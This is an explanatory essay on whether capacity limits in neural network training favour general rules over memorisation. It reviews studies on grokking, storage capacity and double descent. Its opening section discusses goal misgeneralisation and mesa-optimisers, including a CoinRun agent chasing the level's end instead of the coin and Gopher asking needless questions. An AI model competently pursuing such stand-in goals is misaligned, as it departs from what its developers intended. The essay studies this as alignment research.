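# Do capacity limits in training favour general learning that generalises beyond intended goals?

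## What the claim says and what it assumes

A computer program that learns addition from examples can do so in two ways. It can store every sum it has seen in a table with its answer, or it can find the rule for adding. Both methods get every example right, but only the rule gives answers to sums outside the examples. A full table for the numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 entries, one for each ordered pair, whereas schoolbook addition needs only 200 facts about single digits (ten digits against ten, each with or without a carry) and a way of moving from one column to the next. If the numbers run up to 999, the table grows to a million entries, but schoolbook addition still needs only the same 200 facts.

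A learner that can store only a few hundred facts must therefore find something like the rule, or fail. Some researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, see this as the beginning of a safety problem. A learner with limited capacity might acquire general ways of solving problems, carry them into situations its developers never trained it for, and use them there to pursue goals that nobody chose.

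The learners are mostly neural networks. A neural network uses adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn an input into an output. A small experimental network has thousands of parameters, and a large language model has hundreds of billions or more. Training changes the parameters in small steps to lower the training loss, which measures how far the network's outputs on the training examples are from the right ones. Language models are usually trained in two stages. In pretraining, they learn to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. In fine-tuning, developers train the same network further on a much smaller set of examples, for instance to make it follow instructions. If a table and a rule both give the right answers on the training examples, they have the same training loss, so something else must determine which one the network learns.

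### The three links

The claim is a chain:

1. A capacity limit, meaning a ceiling that makes some solutions impossible for the learner, favours a general solution (a rule or procedure that gives right answers on cases absent from training) over memorising (storing the answers to particular training examples).
2. The general solution also works out of distribution, that is, in situations unlike those that training sampled from.
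3. In those situations the system uses it for something its developers did not intend.

Each link needs evidence of its own, because any of them can hold while the next one fails.

A capacity limit does not guarantee a general solution. A list of telephone numbers has no shorter form, so a network too small to store the list will get many of the numbers wrong. Even where a rule exists, the network may be too small to learn it. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) on division in modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of remainders. Their smallest networks did badly on both the training examples and unseen ones. A network can also learn something other than a table of answers or a general rule. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked inside several language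 models and found that they do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", meaning many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as a number falling within a certain range, and that together usually produce the right answer.

A compact solution may also fail to generalise. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, trained a one-layer transformer on all 10,000 two-digit sums, written in the form 49+07=056. It got 92% of them right, averaged over five training runs. Because the training set contained every pair, that score doesn't measure performance on unseen sums. But a transformer of that shape normally has only a few thousand parameters, far too few to store 10,000 separate answers at the storage rates given below, so the network had very probably learned something more compact than a lookup table. When Shintani added another leading zero to every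 number in the same sums, as in 049+007=0056, the score fell to 0.08%. Training on both layouts raised it to 44%, but the network still failed on genuine three-digit sums.

Other solutions generalise well beyond their training data and still do only what their developers wanted. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) describes the Neural GPU, a network that Kaiser and Sutskever trained only on examples of binary addition and multiplication. It could then add and multiply much longer numbers than those in its training examples, as intended, although its success depended heavily on the random starting point of training.

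Finally, unintended generalisation can occur even when capacity is plentiful. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) gave DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model Gopher a prompt containing ten worked examples. In each example, the computer asked a user for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluated an expression. When the expression had no unknowns, as in 6 + 2, Gopher produced the question "What's 6?" before giving an answer. It had learned to put at least one question to the user. Ten short examples do not strain a model of that size. The error arose because every example fitted both the intended task and the wrong one.

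### Kinds of capacity

"Capacity" covers several different ceilings, and evidence about one of them does not automatically carry over to another.

| Ceiling | What it restricts | Where a large language model stands |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | How many adjustable numbers the network has | Plenty |
| Stored bits | How much information training can leave in the parameters | Short against the pretraining text, plenty against a small task |
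| Working memory | How much the network can hold in view while it handles one input | Plenty: current models accept inputs as long as a book |
| Computing steps | How many operations in a row come before an output | Short for a single word, longer if the model writes out its reasoning |
| Size of a fine-tuning update | How far fine-tuning can change the network | The developers choose |
| Genome | How much a parent can pass on through DNA | No direct counterpart |

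The number of parameters and the number of stored bits are easy to confuse. *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (2024) counts parameters separately from the bits needed to write each one down, and multiplies the two to estimate the model's total size. Trained networks hold much less retrievable information than that product. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-family models on random data, which has no rule to find, so the models had to store everything they got right. They estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter. Song and Ye used a similar method and measured only about 0.8 in their small transformers, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) takes a range of 2 to 4 from earlier work on language models. The rate evidently depends on the network and on how it is trained and tested, but all these estimates are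 within a factor of about five.

A large model doesn't have enough capacity to memorise its training text word for word. For example, at 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters trained on ten trillion words has room for about a third of a bit per word, whereas picking one word out of a vocabulary of 50,000 takes almost sixteen bits. Because text is predictable, storing it would take a good deal less than sixteen bits per word, but the whole text still wouldn't fit. Facts also take up a lot of capacity. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a public database, after a hundred passes through it.

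Fine-tuning data, by contrast, needs very little of a large language model's storage. Ten thousand answers of a hundred bits each total a million bits, and the same model can store more than three trillion. Storage is therefore severely limited in pretraining but hardly limited in ordinary fine-tuning, unless developers restrict which changes fine-tuning can make. Anyone who argues from scarce storage has to specify which stage they mean.

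Different capacity limits may push in opposite directions. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) suggest in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that pressure to keep a solution short favours a network that works out its answers as it runs, while pressure to keep the computation short favours one with much of the work already done in training.

### A limit or a preference

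Training may also produce a short solution when the network has room for a long one. This tendency towards solutions with short descriptions is a simplicity preference, and the literature does not always distinguish it from a capacity limit. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the forum version of the 2019 argument by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, lists three sources of "simplicity bias" together: an explicit penalty or constraint that the developers build in, a bias from the network's architecture, and the limited size of the model.

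If only the capacity limit keeps a network from memorising, then a bigger network should go back to memorising, and generality should fade as models grow. If training favours general solutions even without that limit, bigger networks will find them too, and the capacity limit explains little.

Song and Ye's experiment shows how to tell the two apart. They trained networks on half of all possible divisions modulo a prime number and calculated how many bits it would take to store the answers if these followed no pattern. For the prime 113, their formula gives about 43,000 bits, which at their measured storage rate requires a network of roughly 55,000 parameters. Over a range of sizes above that point, networks generalised at once with no phase of memorising first, whereas they should have started to memorise as soon as the answers fit if the ceiling alone mattered. Only still larger networks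 fitted the training examples early and generalised to unseen ones later, a delay known as grokking. Song and Ye's explanation is that both memorising and generalising get faster as networks grow, but memorising speeds up more and at some size becomes the faster of the two.

This is evidence that a capacity limit does not fully explain generalisation, at least for small networks and modular arithmetic. It does not quite establish that training favours simplicity either, since training can settle on a solution because it reaches that one sooner. Morris and colleagues report a result closer to a true capacity limit, in which language models memorised until their capacity was full and then began to generalise.

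### Abilities and goals

The claim requires a general ability, something that directs that ability, and a reason to expect that the direction is wrong. A pocket calculator has only the first of these. It can do sums in general, but it has no goals, so it would be odd to worry about what it might do once it is in use.

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what a system is "optimized to do" from what it "optimizes for". In their example, a designer searched through possible bottle cap shapes for one that keeps water in the bottle. The cap was optimized to do that, but it doesn't search for anything itself. They call a system an "optimizer" only if it internally searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A trained network that does this is a learned optimiser (the literature says "mesa-optimiser"), but a network can be very general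 without being one.

The intended goal is what the developers wanted the system to pursue. A stand-in goal, which many papers call a proxy, is a different goal that produces the same or nearly the same behaviour during training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach the doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent would earn the same reward there whether its goal was to reach a door or to reach something red. The two goals would lead to different behaviour only in a maze with blue doors and other red objects. Goal misgeneralisation happens when a system competently pursues a stand-in goal in a new situation where that goal departs from the intended one.

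Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent that learned the wrong goal in a video game called CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end. Putting the coin in random places in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, so the agent could keep its skill without the wrong goal.

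The definitions exclude agents that fail through lack of ability, such as one that bumps into walls. Langosco and colleagues require that the agent earns little of the intended reward, and that its path is more probable if it is seeking some reward than if it is following a fixed policy with no aim. Shah and colleagues add that the system must be capable of the intended task in the new situation. They count it as capable if a little prompting or further training would quickly get it to do the task. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains why the distinction matters, using the example of an agent that plans with one model of how the world works and another of what is worth achieving. If the model of what is worth achieving is wrong, a better model of the world makes the agent more effective at the wrong thing.

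None of these definitions requires the network to want anything, or even to represent a goal internally. Shah and colleagues ask only whether the behaviour is consistent with pursuing a goal. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) cautions that the examples so far conclusively show goal misgeneralisation only in behaviour. It also allows that this limitation may not matter much, because a sufficiently capable system that behaves as if it had the wrong goal is misaligned for practical purposes, whatever its internal representations.

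Langosco and colleagues give two preconditions for goal misgeneralisation, and neither involves capacity. Training must be varied enough to produce robust abilities, and some proxy must track the intended goal in training but not afterwards. They mention simplicity only as one reason a network might learn the proxy, which may rest on features that are easier to learn. Anyone who claims that a capacity limit causes a network to learn the wrong goal therefore has to show that the limit itself makes the network more likely to learn the proxy than the intended goal.

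The best-known versions of the claim come from two discussions. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues argued that pressure towards compact solutions could produce learned optimisers, whose objectives might differ from the one their developers trained them on. In an online conversation between the alignment researchers Ngo and Yudkowsky in September 2021, Ngo proposed that the limited amount of information the genome can carry had made humans better at novel tasks and what he called "more agentic", and Yudkowsky agreed. Ngo presented this as a difference between humans and neural networks, and used it to argue that AI systems could become more intelligent than people while being less agentic.

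## When a model is too small to store its training data

The first step in the argument is that a network without enough room to store its training data will learn a general solution instead. Testing this requires knowing, in bits, how much the network can store and how much space its training data would need. Researchers can then compare networks that are too small for their data with networks that have room to spare.

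### How to measure storage in bits

Morris and colleagues point out that a language model can add two numbers correctly without having seen that sum before, so its correct answers on ordinary text draw on both stored examples and general knowledge. The researchers distinguish unintended memorisation, which is information a trained model holds about its particular training set, from generalisation, which is information about the process that produced the data. They measured capacity on random data because it rules out generalisation.

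The measurement treats the model as a tool for compression. If the model gives a symbol probability q, someone who has the model can write that symbol down in −log₂ q bits, so a confident and correct prediction costs almost nothing. Morris and colleagues generated sequences of 64 symbols from a vocabulary of 2,048. Without the model, each symbol takes log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits and each sequence takes 704. For the whole training set,

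memorised bits = bits needed without the model − bits needed with the model.

A model that guesses saves no bits, and a model that has stored every sequence saves all 704 bits per sequence. Capacity is the largest saving that a given kind of model achieves on any dataset.

To find that maximum, they trained networks of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on larger and larger random datasets, for a million steps each. The networks memorised small datasets completely, but beyond a certain dataset size the number of memorised bits stopped growing. One network with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, enough to store about 36,000 sequences.

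The plateau rose almost in proportion to the number of parameters, averaging 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit parameters and 3.83 with 32-bit parameters. Doubling the precision added only 9%. Individual networks ranged from 2.86 to 4.23 bits per parameter. All these figures are lower bounds, because networks might store more with a better training method.

### When the data outgrow the model

Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment on real text, where a model can also beat chance by learning how the language works. They took passages of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) from FineWeb, a large collection of web text, and removed duplicates. To separate memorisation from knowledge of the language, they compared each model with a reference model that had learned from far more text. If the reference model predicted a passage equally well, they attributed the smaller model's performance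 to generalisation. They counted as memorisation only the amount by which the smaller model predicted a passage better than the reference model did.

As the training set grew, the models at first memorised more of it. Just before the set exceeded their capacity, their predictions on unseen text were getting worse. Once it exceeded their capacity, at roughly 100,000 passages depending on model size, memorisation fell and the predictions began to improve. Researchers call this pattern double descent.

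Morris and colleagues found further evidence of this when they gave models the first 32 tokens of training passages. Models with very small training sets completed every passage exactly, but models with large training sets completed training passages hardly more often than passages they had never seen. For these models, an exact completion was not evidence of storage, because the model could have predicted the text from general knowledge of the language.

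Full-size language models are trained on far more data than they can store. Morris and colleagues cite a Llama 3 model from 2024 with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. They estimate the text at about 7 terabytes, nearly 2,000 times as much, and this is a low estimate because it allows less than four bits per token. If the model spread its capacity evenly, it would have one bit for every 520 tokens. Storing the whole text would take more than 15 trillion parameters, about one per token.

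This calculation applies a rate from networks of at most 20 million parameters to a model 400 times larger. Morris and colleagues provide a partial check on larger models. They fitted a formula that uses the ratio of a model's capacity to the size of its training set to predict how well an outsider could tell, from the model's loss on a passage, whether the passage was in that set. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on three different datasets, the formula predicted scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95, where 0.5 means guesswork. The measured scores were 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96. According to the same formula, an outsider can do no better than guess when a model has a hundred or more training tokens per parameter, and the Llama model has almost 1,900. This result applies to an average passage. A passage that recurs many times in ordinary training text may well be stored, but Morris and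 colleagues had removed such repetitions from their data.

This shortage of storage may be what makes models generalise, but that is harder to establish. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model which can no longer memorise individual examples has to share information between them, which leads it to generalise. In support of this theory, models began to generalise when the data exceeded their capacity, and larger models did so only with more data. But the researchers produced this shift by adding data, which makes regularities easier to find for a learner of any size. (They call the shift "grokking", although it appears as the dataset grows, not during a single training run.) A cleaner test keeps the data fixed and changes only the size of the network.

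### Division modulo 113

Song and Ye ran that test on networks learning division modulo 113. In this arithmetic, a divided by b is the number c between 0 and 112 for which b × c and a leave the same remainder when divided by 113. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 57, because 2 × 57 = 114, which leaves a remainder of 1. There are 113 choices for a and 112 for b, which cannot be zero, so there are 12,656 possible divisions. The networks trained on a random half of them, 6,328, and were tested on the other half.

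Song and Ye estimate that storing these answers requires about 55,000 parameters. Without a pattern, each answer takes log₂ 115 ≈ 6.85 bits, because there are 115 possible symbols (113 numbers and the signs for division and equality). The training half therefore takes 6,328 × 6.85 ≈ 43,300 bits, which they divide by their measured rate of 0.785 bits per parameter.

The rate comes from the same random-data method, applied to networks of roughly 5,500 to 21,000 parameters. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a network of only 12,000 parameters would have had enough room. Song and Ye trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step, and with strong weight decay, which keeps shrinking the parameters. Both probably make individual answers harder to store. So whether a network is too small to memorise its data depends on the training method as well as the number of parameters.

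The smallest networks failed on both halves of the data. Networks began to get nearly everything right at slightly under 55,000 parameters. At the measured storage rate, networks of that size couldn't quite have stored their training answers, yet they correctly answered thousands of divisions they had never seen. This is good evidence that a network can learn a general solution even when it lacks the room to store its training data.

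Somewhat larger networks had room to memorise and still generalised at once, which Song and Ye put down to a race between memorising and generalising. To time memorisation separately, they gave networks an equal amount of random data and counted the epochs (passes through the training set) until the network got 99% of the answers right. The times followed a simple curve:

epochs to memorise ≈ 12.068 × exp(11.109 f),

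where f is the share of the network's capacity that the data would fill. For a network with 200,000 parameters, f is 43,300 / (0.785 × 200,000) ≈ 0.276, and the curve gives about 259 epochs. For a million parameters, f is about 0.055 and the curve gives 22. Five times as many parameters make memorising almost twelve times as fast.

They also fitted a curve for the time to reach 99% on unseen divisions. That time also falls as models get larger, but less steeply, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of parameters. The table combines their fitted curves with times they measured directly for the prime 113.

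| Parameters | Share of capacity the answers would fill | Epochs to memorise random answers | Epochs to generalise on real divisions (fitted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98,700 | 56% | Not reached in 30,000 (two runs) | About 270 |
| 113,500 | 49% | 10,416 and 11,724 (two runs) | About 230 |
| 146,100 | 38% | 814 (average of two runs) | About 175 |
| 200,000 | 28% | 259 (fitted) | About 125 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.5% | 22 (fitted) | Outside the fitted range |
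| 1,543,800 | 3.6% | 17 (average of two runs) | Outside the fitted range |

The network with 98,700 parameters had almost twice the capacity it needed to memorise the random answers, but still failed to do so in 30,000 epochs. A network of that size learns to divide in a few hundred epochs. It therefore learns the rule long before it could have memorised the answers, even though it has the capacity to store them.

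The memorisation curve is less reliable for small networks. Song and Ye left out runs that did not finish within the training budget, about a quarter of the total, so the curve underestimates training time where memorising is slowest. At 113,500 parameters it gives about 2,700 epochs, but the two runs with a longer budget took more than 10,000. To predict where grokking begins, they used a second fit over a narrower range of sizes, which gives about 212 epochs at 200,000 parameters instead of 259.

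With that second fit, memorising becomes the faster process at roughly 240,000 parameters for the prime 113. But grokking began in smaller networks. At about 138,000 parameters, all ten runs already fitted the training half before the test half. Over the ten primes in the main experiment, the predicted and observed sizes rose closely together, but the observed size was typically about 32% smaller than predicted. One possible reason is that the network memorises and learns the rule at the same time, whereas Song and Ye could time memorisation only on random data. A half-learned rule might make the remaining answers easier to store.

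Their definition of grokking is also loose, requiring only that every run show a delay of at least one epoch. In the networks of about 138,000 to 155,000 parameters, the shortest delay in ten runs was two or three epochs, far shorter than the delays that first drew attention to grokking.

Larger primes give stronger evidence that capacity alone does not explain grokking. Storing the answers to half of the divisions modulo 197 would take about 147,000 bits, or 188,000 parameters. Song and Ye tried eighteen network sizes between 110,000 and 10 million parameters, and no size showed a delay in all ten runs. The largest networks could have stored the answers about fifty times over. Grokking returned when Song and Ye reduced the training share from a half to 40%, 30% or 25%. It began at about 760,000 parameters with a 40% share and at about 110,000 with 25%. A smaller training set takes less time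 to memorise and gives the network less to learn the rule from, so the network can again memorise the answers before it learns the rule.

They had predicted, by extrapolating from the smaller primes, that consistent grokking would disappear above a prime of about 168. This was roughly right, though there were five cases of it at 173, 181 and 191.

On this task, extra capacity affected whether networks memorised their training examples before finding the rule, but almost never whether they found it. Of the 17,360 training runs in Song and Ye's map of sizes and primes, only one fitted its training examples and then failed to generalise before its training budget ran out. In another 369, the network reached neither the training nor the test threshold.

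The training settings may have a lot to do with that. Strong weight decay pushes a network away from solutions with large parameters, which could amount to a preference for simplicity. The researchers varied the weight decay, but without any, they could locate both the crossing point and the start of grokking for only two of six primes. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also matters. Networks with 146,100 parameters took 1,507 epochs to memorise at the lowest of three learning rates, 558 at the middle one and 814 at the highest. Developers can therefore change the relative speed of memorising and generalising without changing the number of parameters.

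### Four withheld questions

In Barron and White's *Too Big to Think* (2025), the larger models never learned the rule. Barron and White trained transformers of four sizes on 196 of the 200 additions and subtractions of two single digits, withholding 5+7, 7+5, 5−7 and 7−5. They then tested each model ten times on each withheld question. The smallest model, with 1,460 parameters, was right on all 40 attempts. The models with 5,260, 19,940 and 10.6 million parameters answered all the training questions correctly but were wrong on all 40 attempts at the withheld ones.

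The order was reversed on a second dataset of 50 sentences naming capital cities. The smallest model learned 8.2% of the capitals, and the others learned them all. Barron and White conclude that a small model has to learn the underlying structure because it cannot memorise its data word for word, while larger models can and do memorise theirs.

That would support the claim about capacity limits if it held generally, but the 40 attempts cover only two sums and two differences, and the two sums are the same one in reverse order. Asking each question ten times shows that the model answers consistently, but it doesn't add new cases. Barron and White give one score per model, and they got the same scores when they repeated the experiment with the same dropout and weight decay for all models.

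Their scoring method also favours a model whose performance fluctuates. They tested each model every 250 steps over 30,000 steps of training, about 120 times in all, and reported its best result on a test that included the withheld questions. The smallest model reached 100% several times. The model with 5,260 parameters briefly got a couple of the withheld additions right early on, but lost them again after about 5,000 steps. Reporting the best result doesn't explain why the larger models never passed, but it may make the smallest one look steadier than it was.

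The smallest model also did not learn to add in general. Barron and White tested it on numbers up to 19, leaving out questions with only single-digit numbers. It got 0% of the additions and 4.75% of the subtractions right. They describe its success on the withheld questions as "narrow extrapolation within the training domain", which seems fair, since the model filled four gaps in a table of 200 entries. The test was hard because the model had never seen a two-digit number as an input, but a model that had learned a rule for addition in the usual sense would have passed.

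It is also doubtful that the smallest model was too small to memorise the sums. The answers to single-digit questions run from −9 to 18, which makes 28 possibilities, or at most 4.8 bits each, so all 196 training answers take at most about 940 bits. At Song and Ye's rate, 1,460 parameters can store about 1,150 bits, and at Morris and colleagues' rate about 5,300. Neither rate comes from this network, so the comparison is rough, but all the answers would fit at either rate. The model's failure with the capitals doesn't show that it lacked room for the sums, because 50 names spelled out letter by letter probably take more space.

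Barron and White then trained the models on sums and capitals together, and the effect disappeared. No model got any of the 40 attempts right. The smallest model's accuracy fell to 31% on addition and 39% on subtraction, counting the questions it had trained on, and it learned 2% of the capitals.

The result for the model with 5,260 parameters is more informative. It learned each dataset perfectly when trained on that dataset alone. When trained on both together, it got about 95% of the additions, 97% of the subtractions and 88% of the capitals right, so it had evidently run short of capacity. Barron and White remark that this should have pushed it towards the rule for addition, which would have freed some capacity, but it still got every withheld question wrong.

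Barron and White's large models also behaved differently from Song and Ye's, which nearly always found the rule in the end. Barron and White kept training their largest model to 1.5 million steps in case it was about to grok, but it never got a withheld question right. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. A network with 10.6 million parameters can memorise 196 answers almost immediately, and this one had only weak weight decay to move it away from that solution afterwards. Its learning rate during the extended training was also a ten-thousandth of the small models' starting rate. However, the three smaller models shared one learning rate, so learning rate can't explain why the model with 1,460 parameters succeeded and the one with 5,260 failed.

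### Rules and exceptions in one network

Real training data contain both regularities and facts that follow from no rule. An English speaker can form "jumped" from "jump" but has to remember "went". In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) analyse a simplified version of the problem of learning both, which they can largely solve mathematically.

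In their model, every example is a list of d random numbers with a label of +1 or −1. A fixed rule labels most examples by multiplying each number by a hidden weight, adding the results and taking the sign. The remaining fraction ε of examples, called facts, get their labels from a coin toss. The learner sees all the labels without knowing which came from the rule. It has to keep two error rates low, one for applying the rule to new examples and the other for recalling the labels of the facts it was trained on.

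A linear classifier, which can only multiply, add and take the sign, cannot do well on both new examples and the facts. If it found the hidden weights exactly, it would be perfect on new examples and wrong on half of the facts, since the coin tosses have nothing to do with the rule. Adjusting its weights to fit the facts makes it less accurate on the rule. Developers can trade one error against the other by changing the regularisation, a penalty on large weights, but no setting makes both errors low.

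When the data contain facts as well as a rule, a model too small to learn both won't necessarily keep the rule. With little regularisation, the linear classifier uses some of its few weights on the facts and does worse on the rule. Something similar may have happened to Barron and White's smallest model, which lost most of its arithmetic ability when capitals were added to the training data. The example is less artificial than it looks, because pretraining text is full of names, dates and other facts.

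A wider network can escape the compromise. Farné and colleagues studied networks with a fixed, random first layer and a trainable output layer. When such a network is very wide, its answer to an input is a weighted sum over the training examples, in which similar examples count for more. For their purposes, a formula with two terms captures the similarity between two inputs:

K(ρ) = μ₁² ρ + μ⋆² ρ²,

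where ρ measures how closely the inputs point in the same direction. It is 1 for an input compared with itself. For two different random inputs with many numbers each, it is close to 0. With d = 1,000, for example, ρ is typically around 0.03 and ρ² around 0.001.

The first term carries information from one example to another, and the network uses it to learn the rule. The second term is almost zero between different examples, so it matters mainly when the network meets a training example again. It lets the network correct its answer for that example while barely changing its other answers, which is necessary for storing an exception. The linear classifier has only the first term.

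How well the two tasks coexist depends on the balance between the terms. For training on squared error, Farné and colleagues derive the best balance exactly:

(μ⋆/μ₁)² = π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1.

This balance is about 0.94 with 10% facts and about 1.45 with 20%, so a higher share of facts requires a larger second term. At this balance and with almost no regularisation, the network memorises every fact, and its error on the rule is the lowest that this type of network can achieve with this kind of training.

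In one of the paper's examples, a tenth of the labels are facts and there are about two rule-following examples for each of the d numbers. The network's best error on the rule is 20.84%, compared with 20.08% for an ideal learner that is given the process that generated the data. The linear classifier can also reach 20.84%, but only if it fails to store many of the facts. In this example, the network's additional capacity doesn't help it learn the rule better, but lets it store the facts without increasing its error on the rule.

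The ideal learner's advantage grows with more data. With four times as many examples, its error falls to about a quarter, while the error of the squared-error networks falls only by half. Farné and colleagues found much the same for another common training method. They leave open whether training the network's first layer as well could close the gap without losing the facts.

They also tested networks with fully trained layers on photographs. The networks had to learn a rule, telling cats from dogs, and memorise facts, the random labels on 1,228 pictures of cars among the 6,144 training pictures. After training each network, they froze everything except the output layer and refitted that layer with different amounts of regularisation. With two trained layers, some conflict between the two tasks remained, but with four, the amount of regularisation that was best for telling cats from dogs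 also reproduced the label of every car. This task is easier than the mathematical version, where nothing about an example shows whether it is an exception. Cars look nothing like cats or dogs, so a network can separate the exceptions by their appearance.

A large network can therefore both store facts and learn a rule, two things Barron and White thought were in conflict. But extra capacity does not ensure that a network learns the rule. Barron and White's larger models, with 19,940 and 10.6 million parameters, learned all 50 capitals and every sum in the training set but still got 5+7 wrong.

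## Why large models can also settle on simple rules

Song and Ye's largest networks could easily have stored their answers, so something other than limited capacity must have led them to the rule. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes the best-known evidence of this kind, published by Zhang and colleagues in 2017. They found that networks with millions of parameters could learn completely random labels, and that the same networks generalised well when the labels were real. Random labels can only be learned by memorising them, so the networks had the capacity to memorise.

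Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, explains such results by contrasting restrictions with preferences. Suppose a statistician wants to draw a curve through some points without letting it swing wildly between them. One way is to allow only straight lines and parabolas, which is a capacity limit. Another is to allow powers of x up to x¹⁵ but charge more for the higher ones, by minimising

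misfit + Σ γʲ wⱼ²,

where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ and γ is a number greater than 1. If γ is 2, a coefficient of 1 costs 2 on x and 32,768 on x¹⁵. Points on a straight line then get a straight line, but the curve can still bend if the data require it. Wilson tried this on three problems with different amounts of data. The penalised polynomial always did at least as well as a parabola or an unpenalised polynomial of the same order.

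### Double descent

In neural networks, the preference is harder to see because much of it comes from the architecture and the training method. Experiments on double descent gave an early sign of it. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet18 image classifiers of various widths, up to the standard 64, for 4,000 epochs each. The training data were small photographs in ten categories, 15% of them with a wrong label. As width increased, the error on unseen pictures fell, then rose to a peak near the width at which a network could just fit every training label, including the wrong ones. The error fell again in still wider networks.

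Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that a network at the peak has effectively only one way to fit the data, so fitting the wrong labels distorts everything else it learns. A wider network has many ways to fit the same data, and training finds one in which the wrong labels cause less distortion.

*From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, discusses a linear model in which mathematicians can work this out. *From Approximation to Emergence* considers fitting p parameters to n noisy examples. When many solutions fit exactly, gradient descent (the usual method of training in small downhill steps), started near zero, selects the one with the smallest parameters. In the simplest case, with many independent inputs of equal variance, noise of variance σ² adds about

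σ² / (p/n − 1)

to the test error once p is larger than n. With 100 examples, that is 10σ² for 110 parameters, σ² for 200 and a quarter of σ² for 500. The same selection rule also shrinks the network's estimate of the real pattern, so whether the total error keeps falling depends on how strong the pattern is compared with the noise.

Later work looked for what changes inside networks beyond the peak. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) measured effective dimensionality, roughly the number of directions in parameter space that the data determine, and found that it rose and fell with the test error. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) estimated how many parameters a network effectively uses on a given input, and found that beyond the peak this number kept rising for training inputs but fell for test inputs. In *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022),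 networks were most sensitive to small changes in the input near the peak, and larger networks were less sensitive. By these measures, a network with more parameters can end up computing a simpler function. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), the mathematics of double descent is rigorous for linear and closely related models, but a full account for deep networks "remains elusive".

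The peak in error appears in fewer settings than the second fall. Nakkiran and colleagues saw the strongest peak with wrong labels, and on the ten-category photographs with correct labels they found only a plateau. The peak also mostly disappears if developers stop training when performance on held-out data is best, although the researchers still saw it in one setting. These exceptions don't support the theory that only a capacity limit prevents memorising, because without the peak, larger networks do better throughout.

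### Counting the solutions

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, gave a more general reason why a learner with plenty of room might still find a compact solution. He was disputing Ngo's claim about the genome, and his argument covers any local search, meaning a process that improves a solution by small changes, as both evolution and gradient descent do. It goes as follows:

1. A network has N parameters, more than it needs, so a great many settings of them fit the training data almost perfectly.
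2. Suppose that one solution works as soon as M of the parameters have particular values. The other N − M can then take any values at all.
3. The smaller M is, the more settings contain that solution, and the larger the region it fills in the space of all settings.
4. A local search is more likely to come across a large region than a small one.
5. A solution that fixes few parameters has to fit all the information it needs into those few, so the search tends to find compressed solutions.

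At 4 bits per parameter, each parameter can take 16 values. A solution that fixes 100 parameters leaves ten more free than one that fixes 110, so its region of parameter space is 16¹⁰ = 2⁴⁰ times larger, or about a trillion times.

The total number of parameters does not affect this ratio, because each added free parameter multiplies the size of both regions by 16. The argument therefore explains why a larger network need not go back to memorising, but it gives no reason to expect the preference for simple rules to be stronger in one.

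The argument also treats parameters as independent, with each one either fixed exactly or completely free. In a real network, a spare neuron disturbs the output unless its outgoing weights are close to zero, so those weights are not free. Solutions also differ in how precisely they fix each parameter. A solution that needs only the right sign for each of 110 parameters fixes 110 bits, so it fills a far larger region of parameter space than one that needs exact 4-bit values for 100 parameters, which fixes 400 bits. Counting bits instead of parameters would improve the argument.

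The other assumption is that search finds regions in proportion to their size. Gradient descent starts from a particular place and follows the slope, which may lead it to a small region first. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) tested this on networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1, so the size of a region is the number of weight settings in it. They used an algorithm from physics to estimate how many settings fitted all the training examples and how test accuracy varied among those settings. They then compared the most common accuracy with that of networks trained by gradient descent. The table gives their results for recognising handwritten digits, where guessing would score 10%.

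| Training examples | Most common accuracy, about 76,000 parameters | Gradient descent, same network | Most common accuracy, about 152,000 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 68.7% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 77.1% |

With 600 examples, a setting picked at random from those that fit them would typically get three quarters of new digits right, so solutions that generalise outnumber those that don't. Doubling the size of the network made the typical solution slightly better. On a second dataset, pictures of clothing, doubling the size improved the typical solution with 30 and 600 examples and made almost no difference with 300.

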